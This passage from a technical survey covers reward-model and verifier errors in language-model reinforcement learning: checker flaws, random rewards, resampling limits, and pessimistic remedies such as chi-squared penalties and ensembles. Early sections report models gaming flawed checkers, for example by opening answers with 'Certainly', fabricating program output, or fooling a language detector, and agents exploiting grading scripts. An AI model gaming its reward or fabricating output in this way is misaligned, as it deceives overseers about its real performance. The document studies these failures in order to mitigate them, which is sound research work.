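| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Under the "Certainly" checker, the models learned to open with that word and then usually solved the sum correctly. Once every answer passed, the models had nothing left to learn from, and their accuracy stopped rising. Under the "python" checker, they wrote what looked like a program and made up its output.

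Two quantities largely predicted which of these would happen. One was how common the accepted phrase was before training. The other was the average true advantage of answers containing the phrase, which measures whether those answers were better or worse than average. Four of the three-word phrases tested show the pattern.

| Accepted phrase | Initial frequency | Average true advantage | Final accuracy |
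|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |

The phrase "Let me verify" did no harm because it was fairly rare and usually appeared with wrong answers, so training made it rarer. "Reason step by" was common enough to become dominant in the model's responses, and the model ended up repeating its instructions instead of answering.

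The initial error rate was a poor predictor of the results. When Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted near misses, accepting only those above or only those below the right number, f started lower but the results were worse. A checker that accepted "python" only half the time did little damage, because correct answers still earned more reward. The flaw had no effect on an instruction-tuned Qwen model, because it never wrote "python" during training.

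Clustered rejections were much less harmful. When the checker rejected every answer in English, f was zero and t was close to zero at the start. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, while OLMo learned to insert repeated English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then improved at arithmetic. But if a checker rejected every correct answer on some topic, the policy would have nothing to learn from there.

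Ordinary checkers can fail in the same way. Gupta and Joshi describe a run judged by a language model in which 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:", which the judge accepted. Policies don't always exploit a checker's errors more as training continues, though. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026), incomplete unit tests raised the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on new problems by only 0.2, and false acceptances didn't become more common over 800 steps.

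Agents that use tools can also exploit the scripts that grade their work. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 leading models in which the rate of such exploits ranged from 0% to 22.3%. This rate measures the agents' behavior, not how often the scripts are wrong.

### Partial credit

A reward equal to the share of tests passed gives a nearly correct program a high score. If only fully correct programs are useful, this is a milder form of false acceptance. Shang and colleagues found that such partial credit can hold back training when the initial policy is noticeably more likely to produce partly correct outputs than fully correct ones.

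For example, suppose a policy writes a fully correct program 2% of the time, a program that passes 8 of 10 tests 40% of the time, and a program that passes none 58% of the time. With partial credit, the average score is 0.34, so the correct program has an advantage of 0.66 and the nearly correct one 0.46. Weighted by probability, these become 0.013 and 0.184, so the nearly correct program is reinforced 14 times as strongly. Without partial credit, only the correct program has a positive advantage.

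But an all-or-nothing reward often gives no signal. Only 15% of groups of eight programs from this policy contain a correct one, and every program in the other groups scores zero. Partial credit is more useful when correct answers are too rare to find and when improving a partial solution tends to lead to a complete one.

### Gains from random rewards

If the reward is a coin flip that ignores the answer, t equals f and the theory predicts no improvement. But Gupta and Joshi report that Shao and colleagues raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark by 21.4 points with random rewards, compared with 29.1 points with correct ones. Llama and OLMo2 models gained little or got worse, and the gains largely disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

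Shao and colleagues attribute the gains to clipping, a part of GRPO that limits how much one update can change a token's probability. They argue that clipping strengthens tendencies the model already has, and that one of Qwen's tendencies, reasoning in the style of computer code, happens to help with mathematics.

Another explanation is that the model had already seen the test problems. Given the first 60% of a MATH-500 problem, Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reproduce the rest 54.6% of the time, compared with 3.8% for Llama3.1-8B. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) repeated the experiment on newly generated arithmetic problems that the model couldn't have memorized. Performance improved steadily with correct rewards, was unstable with random ones, and collapsed rapidly with reversed ones.

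Neither explanation covers all the evidence. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) found that the clipping effect is too small to provide a learning signal, and that some models outside the Qwen family also gain. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two OLMo-2 checkpoints learned from the same stored answers and the same random rewards, but the outcomes differed. The difference must come from what each checkpoint had already learned, because the same correct answers were rewarded in both cases.

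Shao and colleagues also reported large gains from training on wrong answer keys. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, rechecked those keys and removed 16.4% of the data, mostly because the supposedly wrong answers were right. Qwen2.5-Math-7B trained on the rest scored 9 points lower on MATH-500 than when trained on correct keys, and no higher than when rewarded for any answer in the requested format. When the keys were random numbers, the model ended up worse than before training. These results are strong evidence against the claim about wrong keys, but not against the coin-flip result, because a coin flip uses no key.

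Human mistakes in answer keys did similar damage. Zhu and Kang corrected 372 of 600 examples from a dataset of questions paired with database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave accuracy 5% to 12% lower than training on the corrected ones.

Random rewards can also raise benchmark scores, so a higher score after training isn't enough to show that a checker works. A developer can test the checker by training the same model once with random rewards and once with rewards for format alone, then comparing all three versions on problems newer than the model.

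### Resampling until an answer passes

A developer can also use a checker without training, by drawing answers until one passes. A single draw is correct and accepted with probability pt, and wrong and accepted with probability (1 − p)f. The accuracy of the accepted answer is therefore

pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

Suppose each answer is correct with probability p = 0.1, and the checker accepts correct answers with probability t = 0.95 and incorrect ones with probability f. If answers are drawn until the checker accepts one, the accepted answer is correct 68% of the time for f = 0.05 and 91% of the time for f = 0.01. Drawing more answers can't raise these percentages, because the process stops at the first acceptance. Best-of-N with a pass-or-fail score approaches the same percentages as N grows.

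By the formula, acceptance multiplies the odds of being correct by t/f. Resampling therefore depends on the ratio of the two rates, while the training signal depends mainly on their difference. The language-model judge and the reward model in the first table have similar values of t − f, 0.50 and 0.59, but with p = 0.1, resampling gives an accuracy of 22% with the judge and 77% with the reward model.

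Hard problems need a checker that accepts very few wrong answers. Suppose a checker accepts 95% of correct answers, and 99% of the answers it accepts must be correct. It can then accept only about 0.1% of wrong answers if the policy is right one time in 10, and about 0.01% if the policy is right one time in 100.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) gave an early statement of this limit in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original unit tests of two Python benchmarks as the checker and much larger test suites to decide which programs were correct. Even with unlimited attempts, several weaker models couldn't match a single attempt by GPT-4o. Accepted programs from weaker models were also wrong more often. This follows from the formula even if f is the same for every model. With t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, raising p from 0.1 to 0.5 raises the limit from 68% to 95%.

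The formula applies to one problem at a time, and using the average accuracy for a mixture of problems gives too high a figure. Stroebl and colleagues describe Llama 3.1 8B with a simple model in which 58% of problems are easy (p = 0.87) and 42% are hard (p = 0.13). The checker has t = 1 and f = 0.25. These values give the following results.

| Attempts allowed | Correct answer returned | Wrong answer returned | No answer accepted |
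|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.9% | 11.0% | 33.1% |
| 2 | 64.4% | 17.2% | 18.4% |
| 3 | 67.2% | 21.1% | 11.7% |
| Unlimited | 71.6% | 28.4% | 0% |

Putting the average accuracy of 55.9% into the formula would give 84% instead of 71.6%. Later attempts go mostly to hard problems, where an accepted answer is usually wrong. If the harm from a wrong answer equals the benefit of a correct one, two attempts are best. If the harm is ten times the benefit, not using the model is better. In the experiments, when the harm from a wrong program was four times the benefit of a correct one, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models shown.

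Adding another checker helps if its errors are independent. Two independent checkers with t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 raise the accuracy of accepted answers from 68% to 98% when p = 0.1. But language models used as judges tend to make the same mistakes. Gupta and Joshi cite a finding that nine leading judges carry about as much information as two independent ones. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) warns that adding judges can make a wrong answer more likely to pass. If an answer fools each judge 60% of the time, it gets past a majority of nine 73% of the time, even if the judges decide independently.

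The same paper found that wrong answers from stronger models pass a fixed check more often. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, the share of wrong answers that passed, f, rose from 0.32 to 0.83 as the model producing the answers became stronger. A developer who switches to a better model therefore needs to measure f again. At f = 0.83, resampling could raise a model's accuracy from 50% to at most 55%.

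## Policies chosen for the worst plausible reward

If the reward model is right, the best policy is the one that maximizes its score. A more cautious developer can list every reward function that might plausibly be the true one, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value across the list. Whether this protects against reward model error depends on which functions the list includes.

### Robust Markov decision processes

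A robust Markov decision process has an uncertainty set U, which contains every combination of rewards r and transition probabilities P that the designer considers possible. The robust policy solves

max over π of [ min over (r, P) in U of J(π) ]

This is tractable if the set is rectangular, meaning that the worst case for one state and action places no restriction on the worst case for any other. The worst-case value then has its own Bellman equation:

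V(s) = max over a of min over (r, p) in U(s, a) of [ r + γ × (average of V(s′) under p) ]

Repeatedly applying the equation to every state, starting from any guess for V, shrinks the error by a factor of γ each round. *Distributional Robustness and Regularization in Reinforcement Learning* (2020) credits this method to two 2005 papers, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Without rectangularity the problem can be NP-hard, as Derman, Geist and Mannor (2021) note in *Twice regularized MDPs and the equivalence between robustness and regularization*. A looser condition, which *Efficient Policy Iteration for Robust Markov Decision Processes via Regularization* (2022) calls s-rectangular, lets the errors for different actions in the same state depend on one another. The best policy may then have to randomize.

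Rectangular sets can exaggerate the worst case. Suppose a delivery robot must cross two bridges, and there is always a traffic jam on exactly one of them. A rectangular set that allows a jam on each bridge also allows jams on both, so its worst case for the trip can never happen. In one numerical test in *Robust Markov Decision Process* (2018), the worst-case value of the same policy was 31.5 under an s-rectangular set and 35.6 under a set that linked the errors differently.

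Reward errors are easier to handle than transition errors. If the transitions are known, a policy's value is a weighted sum of rewards, so for many uncertainty sets the worst case has a simple formula, even if the set isn't rectangular.

### Two limits on reward error

Suppose first that every reward may be wrong by up to ε, independently of the others. In the worst case the reward model overrates every output by ε, so a policy's value is

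Ĵ(π) − ε

With many steps and discounting, the last term becomes ε/(1 − γ). This term is the same for every policy, so the robust policy is also the one that maximizes the ordinary score.

Now suppose instead that the mean squared error on reference outputs is at most ε². By the coverage bound, the average error under π is at most ε√C, where C is the policy's coverage coefficient. An error proportional to the density ratio reaches this limit, so the worst case is exactly

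Ĵ(π) − ε√C

This subtracts more from policies that move further from the reference policy. The table applies both limits, set to the actual errors of the spiked model from the first table. That model overrates only the rare output D.

| Policy | Average score | Worst case, each error at most 8 | Worst case, mean squared error at most 0.64 | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 5.41 | −2.59 | 4.61 | 5.33 |
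| Always C | 8 | 0 | 6.16 | 8 |
| Always D | 9 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 92% C, 8% D | 8.08 | 0.08 | 6.27 | 7.46 |

Under the first set, the robust choice is still D, the worst output. Under the second set, it is the policy in the last row, which has a higher true reward than best-of-N achieves at any N (7.12).

The second set also gives a better guarantee. The robust policy's true reward is at least its worst case, which is at least the comparator's worst case, which is at least the comparator's true reward minus 2ε√C_c. So

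regret ≤ 2ε√C_c

The bound no longer depends on the optimized policy's coverage coefficient, which could be enormous under plain maximization. No algorithm can guarantee a much smaller bound, because the lower limit for every algorithm is ¼ε√C_c.

In the earlier example where the reward model overrates one output in 10,000 by 1, plain maximization gets no true reward. The robust policy for ε = 0.01 draws only 0.3% of its outputs from the overrated set and gets 0.975. To compute this policy, we need to know the size of the average error but not which outputs are overrated.

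Independent limits can still be useful if they differ between outputs. *Solving Non-Rectangular Reward-Robust MDPs via Frequency Regularization* (2023) lists the penalty for each shape of set. For independent limits, the penalty is the average limit over the policy's actions. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) gives the simplest case, in which one of two actions scores slightly higher but its score is much less certain. Subtracting each action's uncertainty from its score reverses the choice.

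### The errors behind KL and entropy penalties

Developers usually penalize KL divergence, and this too is equivalent to preparing for the worst case over a set. Brekelmans, Genewein and colleagues (2022), in *Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary*, work out which set. Let Δ(y) be the amount by which the reward model overrates output y, with a negative value if it underrates y. For a penalty of β times the KL divergence, the set contains every Δ for which

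Σ π_ref(y) × exp(Δ(y)/β) ≤ 1

The worst such error for a policy is β times the logarithm of its density ratio at each output, which averages to β times its KL divergence. So if the actual error is in the set, the policy's true reward is at least its penalized score.

The formula limits how much the reward model can overrate a rare group of outputs. For a group with reference probability p, the limit is β × log(1/p). A bound on mean squared error would instead give a limit of ε/√p.

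| Reference probability of the group | Limit with a KL penalty, β = 0.1 | Limit with root mean squared error 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.46 | 0.1 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.92 | 1 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1.38 | 10 |
| 1 in 100,000,000 | 1.84 | 100 |

A KL penalty allows for only slightly more error on very rare outputs than on fairly rare ones, so it protects poorly against heavy-tailed errors. Doubling β doubles every limit in the middle column but also lowers the policy's guaranteed score.

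An entropy bonus, which rewards a policy for acting randomly, has the same effect as a KL penalty whose reference policy chooses all actions with equal probability. That reference policy is reasonable for a robot with four possible moves, but for a language model it would produce random strings of tokens.

These equivalences also save computation. Derman and colleagues solved a 5-by-5 gridworld with uncertain rewards and transitions in two ways, by searching for the worst case at every update and by subtracting the equivalent penalty. The search took 119 seconds and the penalty method took 0.03 seconds, compared with 0.01 seconds for the ordinary problem.

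### Minimax regret

Planning for the worst case can rule out risks worth taking. Suppose a familiar answer is worth 0.4 and a new one is worth between 0.3 and 1. A robust policy chooses the familiar answer because its worst case is 0.1 higher, even though the new one might be worth 0.6 more.

Minimax regret chooses the policy with the smallest worst-case loss relative to the best policy for each possible reward function. The familiar answer could fall short by as much as 0.6 and the new one by only 0.1, so minimax regret chooses the new one. Kevin Regan and Craig Boutilier applied this criterion to Markov decision processes with uncertain rewards in 2009. It takes more computation because each candidate reward function has its own best policy to compare against.

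Minimax regret is also a poor safeguard when the possible gains are as uncertain as the possible losses. If the new answer could be worth anything from −10 to 20, its largest regret is 10.4 and the familiar answer's is 19.6, so minimax regret chooses the new answer even though it could be disastrous. A limit on mean squared error allows the reward model to underrate a rare output by as much as it could overrate it, so the same problem can arise under that limit.

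### Chi-squared penalties

The robust policy for a limited mean squared error maximizes score minus ε√C. A penalty proportional to C itself is easier to optimize and can give the same guarantee. If the penalty is bC, the two-term bound becomes

regret ≤ ε√C_c + bC_c + (ε√C_o − bC_o)

The bracketed term is at most ε²/(4b) for any C_o the optimizer produces. Setting b = ε/(2√C_c) again gives a bound of 2ε√C_c. A larger b makes the policy too conservative, and a smaller b lets it exploit more of the reward model's errors. If C_c is unknown, setting b = ε/2 gives a bound that grows linearly with C_c rather than with its square root. For ε = 0.01 and C_c = 100, this raises the bound from 0.2 to about 0.6.

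Because C is the chi-squared divergence plus one, this is a chi-squared penalty. With a penalty of β × C/2, the best policy multiplies each output's reference probability by

max(r̂(y) − λ, 0) / β

where λ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multiplier grows in proportion to the score, whereas under a KL penalty it grows exponentially. The difference is large in the earlier example where one output in 10,000 is worth 0 but scores 2, and all others have correct scores between 0 and 1.

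| β for the chi-squared penalty | Share of outputs from the overrated set | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.15% | 0.85 |
| 0.01 | 1.1% | 0.94 |
| 0.001 | 10% | 0.88 |
| 0.0001 | 100% | 0 |

With a KL penalty, the average true reward is at most 0.76 for any β. A quantilizer with q = 0.01 does better than either penalty here, at 0.985.

In *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, Huang and colleagues built this penalty into DPO. Their method, χPO, adds the density ratio to the log density ratio that DPO uses as a reward, which combines a chi-squared penalty with a KL penalty. χPO also clips extreme values.

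Huang and colleagues illustrate the advantage with a four-action problem. A safe action is worth 0.5 and makes up half of the reference policy's choices. Two rare actions, one worth 1 and the other 0, each have a probability of 1/(2n), where n is the number of comparisons. The fourth action is worth 0. With n = 10,000, the data contain neither rare action about 14% of the time, and the fitted reward model may then score the worthless one as if it were the good one. In that case, a chi-squared penalty keeps regret against the safe action below about 0.0125 for any β from 0.001 to 0.26, while a KL penalty does so only for β from 0.094 to 0.13. They also construct a harder problem in which no β makes KL competitive.

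χPO was tested by training a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model to summarize Reddit posts. The table gives win rates against a baseline, as judged by GPT-4o.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the standard setting in the first row, the difference is within the margin of error, but a poor choice of β or too much training did far less damage to χPO. Part of this robustness may come from a stronger penalty overall, since χPO also kept the policy closer to the reference in KL divergence at the same β.

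These guarantees assume that the comparisons came from the reference policy. But developers often use public preference data whose source policy they don't know, and *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* presents a pessimistic method for this case.

### Pessimism at inference time

A developer can apply the same penalty without training, using the two-stage algorithm in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, by Huang and colleagues.

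First, it draws N outputs from the reference policy and finds the λ for which their weights, max(r̂ − λ, 0)/β, average 1. Suppose ten draws give five As, three Bs and two Cs, which the spiked model scores 4, 6 and 8 respectively. With β = 0.36, λ is 6.2, so each C gets a weight of 1.8/0.36 = 5, and the As and Bs get zero.

Then it goes through a second batch of outputs and accepts each one with a probability proportional to its weight. It always accepts an output with the highest possible score. If that score is 9, the algorithm never accepts an A or B, accepts a C 64% of the time, and always accepts a D. It returns the first output it accepts, or one extra draw if it accepts none.

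Best-of-N returns a D whenever it draws one, so its true reward falls toward 1 as N grows. This algorithm usually returns a D only if one comes up before it accepts a C, and Cs are 19 times as common. As N grows, its output approaches the robust policy from the earlier table, 92% C and 8% D, which has a true reward of about 7.46.

Leaving out constants, Huang and colleagues prove that

regret ≤ ε√C_c + βC_c + ε²/β

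once N is larger than about 1/β, up to a logarithmic factor. With β = ε/√C_c, all three terms equal ε√C_c. For C_c = 10 and ε = 0.01, this takes on the order of 300 draws. Applying the same accept-or-reject method to a KL penalty could take about e^(1/β) draws, which for β = 0.01 is more than 10^43.

Unlike best-of-N, the pessimistic algorithm uses β to limit the damage from overrated outputs, so a larger N doesn't weaken its guarantee. Its actual performance can still fall as N grows, but not below the guaranteed level.

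Huang and colleagues compared pessimism with best-of-N on grade-school mathematics (GSM8K), mathematics and chemistry questions from MMLU, and harder mathematics problems (MATH). The policy was Phi-3-Mini, and both methods could use up to 8,192 outputs per question. Each cell in the table gives the percentage change in accuracy compared with a single output, first for pessimism and then for best-of-N.

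| Reward model | GSM8K | MMLU | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4 billion parameters) | +0.9 / −5.6 | −0.7 / −5.6 | +3.4 / +3.3 |
| GEMMA-RM (2 billion) | +5.6 / +4.1 | +14.3 / +7.6 | +18.4 / +15.4 |
| LLAMA-RM (3 billion) | +12.0 / +12.1 | +24.5 / +25.4 | +41.5 / +41.7 |
| ARMO-RM (7 billion) | +12.4 / +13.1 | +21.1 / +16.2 | +26.7 / +21.7 |

Only the first gap, with the weakest reward model on GSM8K, is clearly larger than the margins of error. Even there, pessimism prevented a loss but didn't produce a clear gain. The comparison also favors pessimism, because the researchers reported its best β but fixed N at 8,192 for best-of-N. A tuned N would have avoided some of the losses, and should do nearly as well as pessimism on tasks like these, where each answer is either right or wrong.

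### Ensembles

The methods above assume a single limit on the average error. Developers can instead use an ensemble to estimate where the reward model is uncertain. They train several reward models, typically on the same comparisons but from different random starting points, and treat disagreement between them as a sign of likely error.

*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste et al., 2023) describes three ways to combine the scores from an ensemble of reward models. The first takes the mean, which still lets a policy exploit a single member that gives an output a very high score. The second takes the lowest score, which overrates an output only if every member does. The third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean.

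Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three from one formula:

robust score = −β × log( average of exp(−r_i/β) )

Here r_i is the score from member i. The formula considers every way of weighting the members and takes the lowest value of the weighted mean score plus a penalty of β for each nat of KL divergence from equal weights. The result approaches the mean score as β grows and the lowest score as β approaches zero. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the result is their mean minus 1/(2β) times their variance.

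Suppose eight of ten members give an output a score of 8 and two give it a 2. The mean is 6.8.

| β | Robust score | Mean minus variance/(2β) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6.1 | 6.2 |
| 1 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 0.5 | 2.8 | 0.4 |

In the last row, the variance rule gives a lower score than any ensemble member did. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues estimate the typical error at about 71% with five members. They still recommend the variance rule as a default, because the exact formula is sensitive to a single low score when β is small. Their argument is theoretical, and it requires the variance to track the reward model's error.

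The main weakness of ensembles is that their members can share errors. If each of five members had an independent 20% chance of overrating an output, all five would overrate it only 0.03% of the time. But members trained on the same comparisons can all learn to favor longer answers. They then all overrate an overlong answer, and no rule for combining their scores lowers its reward. According to Hahami and colleagues, Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles reduced reward hacking in both best-of-N and PPO, but that their members could share failures. By the same account, taking the minimum score could do worse than taking the mean when the ensemble was small or its members too similar.

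Taking the minimum separately for each output can also be too cautious. Suppose new answers to two prompts score 6 and 2 under one member and 2 and 6 under the other, while the familiar answers all score 3.5 under both. The minimum for each new answer is 2, so the policy keeps the familiar ones. But the new answers average 4 under both members, so applying the worst case to the policy as a whole would choose them.

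### An adversary that changes the last layer

Zhang, Ton and colleagues, in *Mitigating Reward Overoptimization via Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, apply the worst case to the whole policy and need only one reward model. The last step of a typical reward model turns an output into a list of features, e, and adds them up with learned weights. The comparisons determine some weights much more precisely than others. If the features of the training outputs make up a matrix M, the uncertainty in one output's score is

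b × √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e)

where b sets the level of confidence. This is small for outputs that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. Computing it costs little, whereas an ensemble has to run several large models on every output.

Their method, AdvPO, trains the policy against the least favorable weights within the uncertainty. The resulting penalty has the same form as the one above but replaces e with the difference between the policy's average features and those of a set of acceptable reference responses. Unusual features in different outputs can cancel in the average, so the penalty is smaller than if it applied to each output separately. The penalty is zero if the policy's average features match those of the reference responses.

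The researchers report better policies than standard PPO on a dialogue dataset and a summarization dataset, in evaluations that combined human and automatic judgement. Their uncertainty estimate relies on a theorem about infinitely wide networks and assumes that the true reward is close to a weighted sum of the reward model's features. If those features don't encode whether a medical claim is true, no choice of weights can produce a reward that depends on it, so the adversarial search never includes one. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), another version of the same paper, suggests adding features from earlier layers and notes that the method still needs testing on models with around 70 billion parameters.

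### When the set leaves out the truth

Every guarantee in this section fails if the true reward isn't in the uncertainty set, and the set may be based on the same tests that missed the error. Suppose a developer estimates the spiked model's mean squared error from 100 reference outputs. About 37% of the time, the sample contains no D and the estimated error is zero. The penalty is then also zero, and the robust policy returns D every time. Adding a safety margin helps, but the developer can't tell from the sample how large it should be.

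The set of plausible rewards may also be wrong because no reward function describes what people want. If people prefer X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no assignment of rewards to the three outputs fits. A natural goal is then a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. Huang and colleagues prove that good data coverage of such a policy is no longer enough to find a nearly unbeatable one. Any algorithm falls well short on some problem, however many comparisons it has, even though the ideal policy's density ratios never exceed 2. They also give a method that works if the data cover policies that do well against those the method might choose.

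A set that is too large also lowers the true reward, by making the policy too cautious. If D were worth 9, the spiked model would be right, but a policy chosen to allow for a mean squared error of 0.64 would still return D only 8% of the time. Its average true reward would be 8.08 instead of 9. The developer could find out which case applies by labeling some of the robust policy's outputs. About eight in a hundred of them would be D, compared with one in a hundred from the reference policy.
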